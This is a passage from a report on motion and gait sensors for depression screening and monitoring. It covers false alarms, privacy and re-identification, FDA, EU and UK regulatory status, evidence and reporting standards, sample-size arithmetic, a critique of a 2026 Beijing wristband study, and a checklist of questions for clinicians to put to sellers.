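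Finally, someone must be available to respond to alerts. The University of Utah trial that supplied data for *A translationally informed approach to vital signs for psychiatry* collected phone data for 16 weeks and asked patients to complete the PHQ-8 about every two weeks. The team left out the PHQ-9's ninth question, on suicidal thoughts, because the trial was fully virtual and staff could not have responded quickly. A company that sells continuous monitoring has the same problem at night and on weekends, and its customers may assume that someone is watching.

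### Recording people who have not agreed

People can refuse to fill in a questionnaire, or lie on it to protect themselves, but they have much less control over how they walk. This is part of why the technology appeals to clinicians, and it also makes the technology dangerous when others use it.

Hypothetically, an employer could add a walking test to a fitness check, or an insurer could offer a discount in return for wristband data. Among 1,000 employees, the sensor would flag 184 who are not depressed, by the same arithmetic as in the clinic. A clinician can correct the mistake by talking to the patient, but an applicant who is turned down for a job may never learn that there was a flag. Better accuracy would not solve this problem, because the depressed employees whom the sensor correctly identified could fare just as badly.

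Consent given under pressure isn't worth much either. If an employer also called the gait test a health risk assessment, as Boolani and colleagues suggest doing at check-ups, the employer would effectively be giving a secret psychiatric test.

Gait recordings can also identify people. When a classifier is trained and tested on recordings of the same people, it can recognise them by stable differences in how they walk, and those differences would also let someone match two recordings made for different purposes. For example, a company with a named recording from a fitness app could use it to find that person's depression score in a research dataset that contains no names. If the matching software wrongly matches one stranger in 1,000, a search of a dataset with 1,160 people would return the right person and about one other. A search of a million people would return about 1,000 others, but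 age, sex and city would quickly narrow the list.

Removing names is therefore weak protection on its own. Controlled-access agreements add some protection, but they bind only the people who sign them. Enkhbayar and colleagues obtained recordings from 1,160 people under such an agreement. The recordings had no names or other direct identifiers, the applicable rules did not require fresh consent, and the researchers did not try to identify anyone.

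### Who might be better off with a sensor

The best argument for a sensor is that some depressed people won't admit to their symptoms on a form. In the example, the PHQ-9 misses 12 of the 80 depressed people. If the sensor's errors are unrelated to the PHQ-9's, using the sensor to test everyone who scored below 10 would find about ten of the 12. It would also flag 156 people who aren't depressed, so only one in 17 of the people flagged would be depressed.

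When the sensor flags someone as depressed, it is right more often in groups where many people conceal depression. If 40 of the 80 depressed people scored below 10, about one flag in six would be right. Concealment may be common among pilots, soldiers and police officers, who could lose their jobs if they admitted to depression. But they also have the most to fear from an employer who sees the result, so a confidential service, separate from the employer, would have to do the testing.

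Training a classifier on questionnaire labels is also a problem, because depressed people who conceal their symptoms are labeled healthy and the classifier learns to label similar people healthy. A skilled interviewer would identify some of those who conceal symptoms, though people can mislead interviewers too.

Other people can't complete the form because they don't read well, don't speak the language or have dementia. Trials can easily leave these people out. Both German trials required good German, and DISCOVER also required people to be comfortable online. A walking test needs only simple instructions, so it could help screen them. But dementia and stroke change how people walk, so a classifier trained on healthy students would be unreliable for these patients. Researchers would need to test it on them, using interpreters and asking relatives for information when patients can't answer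 for themselves.

The third group already has a diagnosis and needs attention between appointments. A patient who stops going out in February may not see a doctor until April. Kim and colleagues, who used phones to follow older adults during therapy, cite earlier studies in which step counts and time away from home predicted relapse, persistent depression and a poor response to therapy. The evidence is still limited. *Use of Mobile Sensing Data for Longitudinal Monitoring and Prediction of Depression* reports a search of nearly 13,000 articles published between 2012 and 2022, which found nine studies that had followed diagnosed people for at least 12 weeks. Only one distinguished between states such as worsening, relapse and recovery.

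### Screening, prompting and monitoring

The same sensor carries different risks depending on what people do with its output.

| Use | If the sensor is wrong about a well person | If it misses a depressed person |
|---|---|---|
| Screening everyone | An unnecessary assessment, and possibly a label or treatment | The person may feel reassured and nobody may ask again |
| Prompting a clinician to ask questions | A short conversation about mood, sleep and pain | Little is lost if the clinician asks other patients anyway |
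| Monitoring a known patient | An unnecessary call, or an unneeded change of treatment | A relapse may go unnoticed if the clinic relies on alerts |

Screening is the riskiest use because it involves the most people, most of whom are well, and the clinic may know little about them. It is also the use that already has a cheap alternative to the sensors.

The sensor has to do much less if clinicians use it only as a prompt for conversation. The clinician sees that a patient is walking more slowly than last year and asks how things have been. The cause might be depression, a sore hip or a new medication, and all three are worth knowing about. Using the sensor this way would even fit the Canadian advice that clinicians ask about patients' wellbeing and stay alert to depression, as long as the software doesn't turn a score into an automatic referral. The main risk is that clinicians stop asking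 patients who haven't triggered a prompt.

Monitoring can compare patients with their own baselines, but frequent checks produce many false alarms. Suppose a clinic checks 200 patients in remission every week, with a specificity of 95% and a sensitivity of 80%. If 30% of them relapse over a year, about one relapse begins each week. The clinic would get about ten false alerts a week, and only one alert in 12 would reflect a real relapse. Waiting for two abnormal weeks in a row would cut the false alerts to about one every two weeks if the errors were independent, but they often aren't, because a patient with flu or a broken ankle will be inactive for both weeks. Waiting also delays the response to a real relapse.

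Even correct alerts need a trial to show that acting on them helps. *Depression follow up monitoring with the PHQ 9* (2024) describes such a trial of the PHQ-9 questionnaire in 141 general practices in England and Wales. The researchers randomised whole practices because a doctor who had learned to use the PHQ-9 with one patient would still have its questions in mind when seeing the next. *The effect of smartphone-based monitoring and treatment including clinical feedback* describes a trial in bipolar disorder in which some patients get monitoring with feedback from clinicians and others get monitoring without it. If only the first group improves, the benefit comes from having someone respond, and a clinic would gain nothing from buying sensors without also paying for staff.

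## What assurance regulators and clinicians would need

A clinic offered a motion sensor for depression screening can first check whether a regulator has authorised it for that use. The US regulator does not appear to have authorised any such sensor. Authorisation is also only a minimum, because a device can meet the legal requirements and still be less useful than a free questionnaire.

### What is on the market

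The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of authorised wearables, *Medical Devices that Incorporate Sensor-based Digital Health Technology*. Most are heart monitors, sleep tests or glucose sensors. None of the entries from 2019 to September 2025 has depression in its name. The FDA warns that the list is incomplete, and a product's purpose isn't always clear from its name, so a depression screener could be missing or hard to spot.

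The list includes sensors that record movement, such as the ActiGraph LEAP activity monitor. But authorisation of a monitor doesn't cover a depression score that another company calculates from the monitor's recordings. A seller could truthfully advertise an "FDA-cleared sensor" even if the FDA had never reviewed the score.

*FDA Perspective* (Gupta, 2025), an FDA official's presentation on digital mental health diagnostics, gives four examples of authorised products, two for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and two for autism. One of the ADHD products, QbCheck, tracks a person's movement on video during an attention test and reports measures such as hyperactivity, but leaves the diagnosis to the clinician. A similar product for depression would measure psychomotor slowing without claiming to detect the disorder.

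Bloomberg Law's *FDA Approves First Home-Use Headset to Treat Depression in US* (2025) describes a Flow Neuroscience headset that applies electrical currents to the brain. According to Medical Device Network, the headset has been certified in the UK and Europe since 2019, but that certification is for treatment and is irrelevant to screening.

A screening product could be on sale in the EU, UK, Japan or South Korea without appearing on the American list. None appears in the research described so far, but companies can sell devices that researchers never write about. A clinic in those places should ask the seller for the certificate and read the intended purpose on it.

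### Wellness features and medical devices

American law defines a medical device largely by its intended use, so whether the same sensor and software need FDA review depends on what the maker claims. Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), a low-risk product for fitness, sleep or stress management needs no review. The maker may mention some illnesses. For example, it may claim that tracking sleep and exercise can help people live well with anxiety, but not that the product helps treat an anxiety disorder. A product intended for screening falls outside this policy.

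According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products*, software that supports a healthy lifestyle and has nothing to do with disease is not legally a device. If the maker links a healthy lifestyle to a particular disease, the software may be a device, but the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules.

The FDA also lets a wellness product suggest seeing a health professional. The message must not name a disease, call the result abnormal, use a clinical threshold or form part of continuing alerts to manage a disease. For a walking sensor, the rules would probably work like this:

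| Message to the user | Probable status |
|---|---|
| "Your average walking speed fell from 1.2 to 1.1 metres a second this month." | Wellness |
| "Your walking is outside your usual range. A health professional may be able to help." | Wellness, if the maker makes no medical claims elsewhere |
| "Your walking pattern suggests depression." | Medical device |
| "Depression score 0.42. Arrange an assessment." | Medical device |

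The FDA considers a product's advertising and functions as well as its messages, so a company that sold the vaguer notification to clinics as a depression screen would need authorisation. But a consumer app could base that notification on a depression classifier that is wrong three times out of four, and its maker wouldn't have to show the FDA how often it is right. The FDA says that coverage by the wellness policy doesn't establish that a product is safe or effective.

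A maker that claims its device screens for depression may need the De Novo pathway, which the FDA uses for new kinds of device with no authorised equivalent. The FDA can then set special controls, which Gupta says may include clinical testing, software validation and a plan for checking performance after launch. The evidence needed depends on the device's use. A device that measures symptom severity needs accurate and repeatable measurements, while one that monitors patients may need data showing that it detects clinically meaningful changes over time.

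The FDA's guidance on AI devices is only partly final. The agency issued a draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, in January 2025. Al-Faruque (2025), in *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*, describes the draft's approach as covering the total product lifecycle, meaning that makers manage risks and data from design through use. An FDA agenda puts the final version on the agency's B-list, its lower-priority group. In October 2026, Taylor (2026) reported in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI guidance was among the priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

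The FDA's final guidance on software changes, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), describes how a maker can ask the FDA to approve specified future changes in advance, along with the tests each change must pass. Without such a plan, a significant change to a classifier could need a new submission.

### European and British rules

The EU's Medical Device Regulation also starts from a device's intended purpose. Software that provides information for diagnostic decisions belongs at least in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in health, and to class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A manufacturer would probably argue for class IIa on the grounds that a clinician checks everyone the software flags. That argument doesn't cover the people it misses, some of whom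 may be suicidal.

An independent organisation called a notified body must review the maker's evidence for devices in class IIa or higher. For software, EU guidance divides that evidence into three parts, much like the V3 framework: a valid link between the output and the condition, technical performance, and clinical performance.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, such as representative training data, record-keeping and human oversight. AI software that is itself a medical device counts as high-risk if a notified body has to review it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed these duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Device law applies in the meantime, so makers still have to produce clinical evidence.

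The EU's AI Act already bans inferring emotions from biometric data at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission says in its 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices that these exceptions don't cover detecting depression at work. An employer in the EU who added a depression classifier to a fitness check would therefore probably break the law.

Great Britain also regulates by intended purpose, but under rules older than the EU's. Some software that would be class IIa in the EU can be class I in Britain, so the maker can certify it without outside review. A British clinic should therefore ask for the device's class as well as its certificate.

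### What one gait measure had to show

Regulators have already accepted a wearable gait measure for a much narrower use, in drug trials for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. This genetic disease gradually weakens children's muscles, and trials usually test whether a treatment helps by measuring how far the children can walk in six minutes. The company Sysnav proposed using ankle sensors instead to record children's strides in daily life. The resulting measure, called the stride velocity 95th centile, is the speed that only the fastest 5% of a child's strides exceed.

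The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion on stride velocity 95th centile as a secondary endpoint* (2019) accepted the measure only as supporting evidence in trials. The agency wanted more patients and longer follow-up before accepting it as a main outcome. It did so four years later, in the European Medicines Agency's *Qualification Opinion for Stride velocity 95th centile as primary endpoint in studies* (2023), which includes this evidence:

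| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Does the system measure walking correctly? | Over 31 six-minute walks, it differed from physiotherapists' measurements by 0.75 metres on average |
| Does it give the same result again? | ICC of 0.970 in 52 patients, one month apart |
| Do patients differ from healthy children? | Median of 1.56 metres a second in 125 patients and 2.71 in 66 controls |
| Does it agree with the accepted test? | Correlation of 0.66 with six-minute distance in 107 patients |
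| Does it follow the disease? | Median fall of 0.20 metres a second over a year in 28 patients |
| Does it respond to treatment? | Median gain of 0.21 metres a second six months after starting steroids, in a group of 11 |

The agency's committee still had doubts, partly because patients and carers cared more about stairs, fatigue and getting in and out of a chair than about top speed. The committee also rejected the company's claim that a change of 0.10 to 0.20 metres a second is clinically meaningful. Clinicians had rated only 12 children for that analysis, and the four they judged slightly improved had slowed by 0.175 metres a second on average. The committee accepted stride velocity mainly because it correlates closely with the six-minute walk, and only if other established outcomes in a trial support the result.

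Servais, Strijbos and colleagues give averages and standard deviations for stride velocity in *Evidentiary basis of the first regulatory qualification of a digital primary efficacy*. From these we can calculate that patients and healthy children differed by about 2.4 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.96. That is six times the difference in right arm swing between people with and without depression, which was 0.38 standard deviations. Even with the larger difference, the agency qualified stride velocity only for comparing groups of children who already had a diagnosis, not for diagnosing anyone.

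The sensor is also less precise for one child than the published figures suggest. Servais and colleagues give a minimal detectable change of 0.194 metres a second, using an ICC of 0.962. A note to their table identifies this as the ICC for an average of measurements. If that means the average of two recording periods, the ICC for a single period is

0.962 / (2 − 0.962) = 0.93

and the minimal detectable change rises to about 0.27. That is more than the typical decline over a year. Researchers can still use the measure to compare groups in a trial.

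Some of the company's preparation would also apply to a depression sensor. For instance, the company checked the effect of the day of the week and found that patients' weekday and weekend speeds differed by about 7%. A depression sensor that recorded some patients on Mondays and others on Saturdays could have the same problem. But depression has no movement test like the six-minute walk, which regulators already accept, so a new sensor would have to be compared with a diagnostic interview.

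### What a paper should report

Three guidelines set out what researchers should report about medical AI. TRIPOD+AI (2024) covers studies that develop or test a prediction model. STARD-AI (2025) covers studies of diagnostic accuracy, and DECIDE-AI (2022) covers studies in which clinicians first use an AI system with real patients on a small scale. A validation study of a gait classifier could reasonably follow both TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI.

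| Guideline | What researchers should report | What gait papers tend to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI (27 items) | Sample size reasoning, handling of missing data, calibration, fairness, and the full model or access to it | Calibration, the reason for the sample size, and a model that others can run |
| STARD-AI (18 items new or changed from the 2015 STARD list) | How patients entered the study, blinding, time between test and interview, a table of hits and misses, data sources and splits | The table of hits and misses, confidence intervals, and blinding |
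| DECIDE-AI (17 AI-specific and 10 general items) | How clinicians used the output, when they disagreed with it, errors, harms, and software changes during the study | Nearly everything, because the studies stop before clinicians use the classifier |

The right-hand column is a judgement based on the studies described so far, and some papers do better than it indicates. Renz, for example, reported enough data to count the hits and misses, but Boolani and colleagues did not.

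A study can follow a reporting guideline and still be unsound. For example, researchers who put the same people in the training and test sets would meet the reporting requirement as long as they said so. Tools such as PROBAST+AI help to judge bias separately.

### The evidence in order

A clinician can ask for evidence in roughly the order below. Each stage costs more than the one before, so there is little reason to run a trial of a classifier that has already failed on new patients.

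Developers should lock the model before they see any test results by fixing the software version, the sensor position, the values used for scaling and the threshold. They should also decide how to handle failed recordings. Dropping these recordings without reporting it can overstate how many depressed people the sensor finds. If it finds 80% of those with usable data, but a fifth of depressed patients have no usable recording, it finds only 64% of all depressed patients.

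The test should include consecutive patients, meaning everyone eligible who visits the clinic over a set period. Researchers should exclude people already in treatment for depression, but keep those who have back pain or anxiety or who use a walking stick. Every participant needs a semi-structured interview within a few days of the recorded walk, with an interviewer who doesn't know the sensor result. The test should include at least one site besides the developers' own that contributed no training data. Researchers should report results per person rather than per recording or per window of sensor data.

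A good ranking still leaves the question of what a score means. Researchers can check this by fitting the line

log-odds of depression = a + b × t

where t is the total the classifier computes before turning it into a score. Perfect calibration gives a = 0 and b = 1. If b is below 1, the classifier is overconfident, which is common when developers fit it to few people. The invented walker from the first section had t = −0.32 and a score of 0.42. If a test in a new clinic gave a = −1.5 and b = 0.6, that person's probability of depression would be only 16%. The developers could correct the scores with this line, but they would then need to test the corrected version on other patients.

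Researchers should report results at the threshold the clinic will use, broken down by age, sex, ethnicity and use of walking aids. They should also give the PHQ-9 to the same patients, since a comparison with another study's PHQ-9 results could reflect differences between the patients.

One way to compare the two tests is net benefit, which subtracts a penalty for false positives from the number of depressed people found:

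net benefit = depressed people found − w × people wrongly flagged

The weight w depends on how many needless assessments clinicians would accept to find one depressed person. If they would accept nine, w is 1/9. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients in general practice, the sensor found 64 depressed people and wrongly flagged 184, for a net benefit of about 44. The PHQ-9 found 68 and wrongly flagged 138, for a net benefit of about 53. Using the PHQ-9 instead of the sensor is equivalent to finding nine more depressed people with no additional false alarms.

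Accuracy doesn't show that patients benefit. Lui and Mobbs distinguish clinical validity, a measure's relationship to a health state, from clinical utility, which requires evidence that using the measure changes decisions, care or patients' outcomes. For a depression sensor, that evidence would come from the trial against the PHQ-9 described in the previous section.

After a clinic starts using the sensor, it should record the device and app versions and track the share of patients flagged. If the clinic screens 200 patients a month and the sensor normally flags 25% of them, the monthly figure will usually vary between about 19% and 31% by chance alone. A jump to 40% after an update would be a clear warning. A steady rate would be only partly reassuring, because the sensor could be flagging the same number of people but the wrong ones. Interviewing a random sample of flagged and unflagged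 patients each year would help detect this.

### How many people a test needs

The earlier figure of 246 depressed people, for measuring a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 percentage points, comes from this formula:

1.96² × 0.80 × 0.20 / 0.05² = 246

If 10% of the clinic's patients are depressed, researchers have to test about 2,460 people to include 246 with depression. The 2,214 participants without depression would be enough to estimate specificity to within about 1.7 percentage points, so the size of the study depends on how precisely sensitivity must be estimated.

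A study of exactly 2,460 people would have about an even chance of including fewer than the 246 depressed participants it needs. Testing about 2,720 people raises the chance of reaching 246 to 95%. The study would need still more people to make up for unusable recordings.

| Aim | Depressed people | All participants, at 10% depressed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to within 10 points | 62 | 620 |
| Sensitivity to within 5 points | 246 | 2,460 |
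| The same among men, if a third of the depressed participants are men | 738 | 7,380 |
| Showing that the sensor's sensitivity is at most 5 points below the PHQ-9's | About 800 | About 8,000 |

The last row assumes that both tests really find 85% of depressed people, that their errors are unrelated and that the researchers want an 80% chance of success. If the two tests tend to miss the same people, the study can be smaller.

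Interviewing all 2,460 participants for an hour each would take one interviewer more than a year of working time. Researchers can save time by interviewing only a sample of the people who are negative on both tests, though this makes the estimates less precise, as described earlier. They could also recruit where depression is more common, but the results would then apply to that setting.

A trial of patients' outcomes would have to be even larger. If PHQ-9 scores have a standard deviation of 6, it would need about 4,500 flagged patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the half-point average benefit in the earlier example. Finding that many would require screening about 18,000 people.

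### A 2026 study against this standard

*Prospective observational study on behavioral monitoring, disease progression assessment, and screening model* (Wang and Peng, 2026) describes a study at a psychiatric hospital in Beijing. The study follows 202 outpatients with major depression and 100 healthy volunteers for a year, using a Xiaomi wristband and, for people with Android phones, a research app. Its main aim is to find out whether such monitoring is feasible. Although the title mentions developing a screening model, the analysis plan doesn't describe how the researchers would build or test a classifier.

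The study has some of the features a clinician should want. The team recruited patients consecutively and confirmed the diagnosis with the MINI interview. Clinicians rate each patient's symptoms seven times over the year, which helps show whether movement changes along with depression. The team also reports missing data in detail.

For screening, the comparison group is the main problem. Patients averaged 21 on the Hamilton scale and volunteers averaged 1, so almost nobody was near the boundary. The volunteers had no psychiatric history and no parent, sibling or child with one. They were also 12 years older than the patients on average, and they all had to have Android phones, while patients could have iPhones.

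A classifier could therefore do well without any information about movement:

| Rule | Patients flagged (of 202) | Volunteers flagged (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Flag anyone aged 35 or under | 139 | 28 |
| Flag anyone who wore the band too little | 143 | 30 |
| Flag anyone with an iPhone | 88 | 0 |

The age rule has a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 72%, not far below those in some sensor studies. Wang and Peng plan to adjust for age. They could avoid the iPhone problem by analysing only Android users, which would leave 114 patients.

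In the first eight weeks, only 29% of patients wore the band for at least ten hours a day on four days a week, compared with 70% of volunteers. If a sensor needed that much data and detected 80% of the depressed people who provided it, it would detect only 23% of all the depressed people who received one. A two-minute walk in a clinic would avoid most of this loss. Many patients may also not want to take part. The team assessed 842 outpatients and enrolled 202, although some of the others were probably ineligible.

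The study also can't measure gait in much detail. The phone app records movement for 15 seconds every ten minutes, taking a reading every 0.1 seconds. In the invented two-minute walk, stride time varied by 0.035 seconds, which is less than the gap between readings. The design suits research on activity, sleep and changes within patients, but a screening test would need a new study of people without a diagnosis.

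### A checklist for clinicians

A clinic can send these questions to a seller before agreeing to a demonstration. If the seller can't answer the first seven satisfactorily, the clinic should use the sensor only in a research study with consent and ethical approval.

| Ask the seller | Reason |
|---|---|
| Does the authorisation name depression screening, and does it cover this software version? | Authorisation for recording activity or treating depression doesn't cover a screening score |
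| How repeatable is the measure in depressed people, with this sensor in this position? | Measurement error can be larger than the effect of depression |
| Did you fix the model and threshold before the test? | Choosing them afterwards makes the accuracy look too high |
| Did you test consecutive patients without a known diagnosis? | Healthy volunteers and known patients are easier to tell apart |
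| Did a blinded interviewer decide who was depressed? | Questionnaires wrongly label many people, and tiredness or pain can affect both the score and the walk |
| Did you test new people at a site that supplied no training data? | A classifier can recognise people it has seen, or the clinic they came from |
| How many depressed people did you test, and how many did you miss, including those without usable recordings? | Accuracy can hide missed cases, and depressed people may provide less data |
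| Among patients like ours with a given score, how many were depressed? | Scores from a study with equal groups will be too high in general practice |
| What are the results for older people, for each sex and ethnic group, and for people with pain or walking aids? | A good overall result can hide many false alarms in one group |
| How did the PHQ-9 do in the same patients? | The clinic already has a cheap alternative |
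| Has a trial shown that patients do better? | A correct flag helps only if it leads to better care |
| Who checks performance after an update, and will you tell us before changing anything? | New software or a new phone can shift everyone's scores |
| Who can see the recordings, and who responds if a patient is in danger? | Gait can identify people, and a walking test can't ask about suicide |
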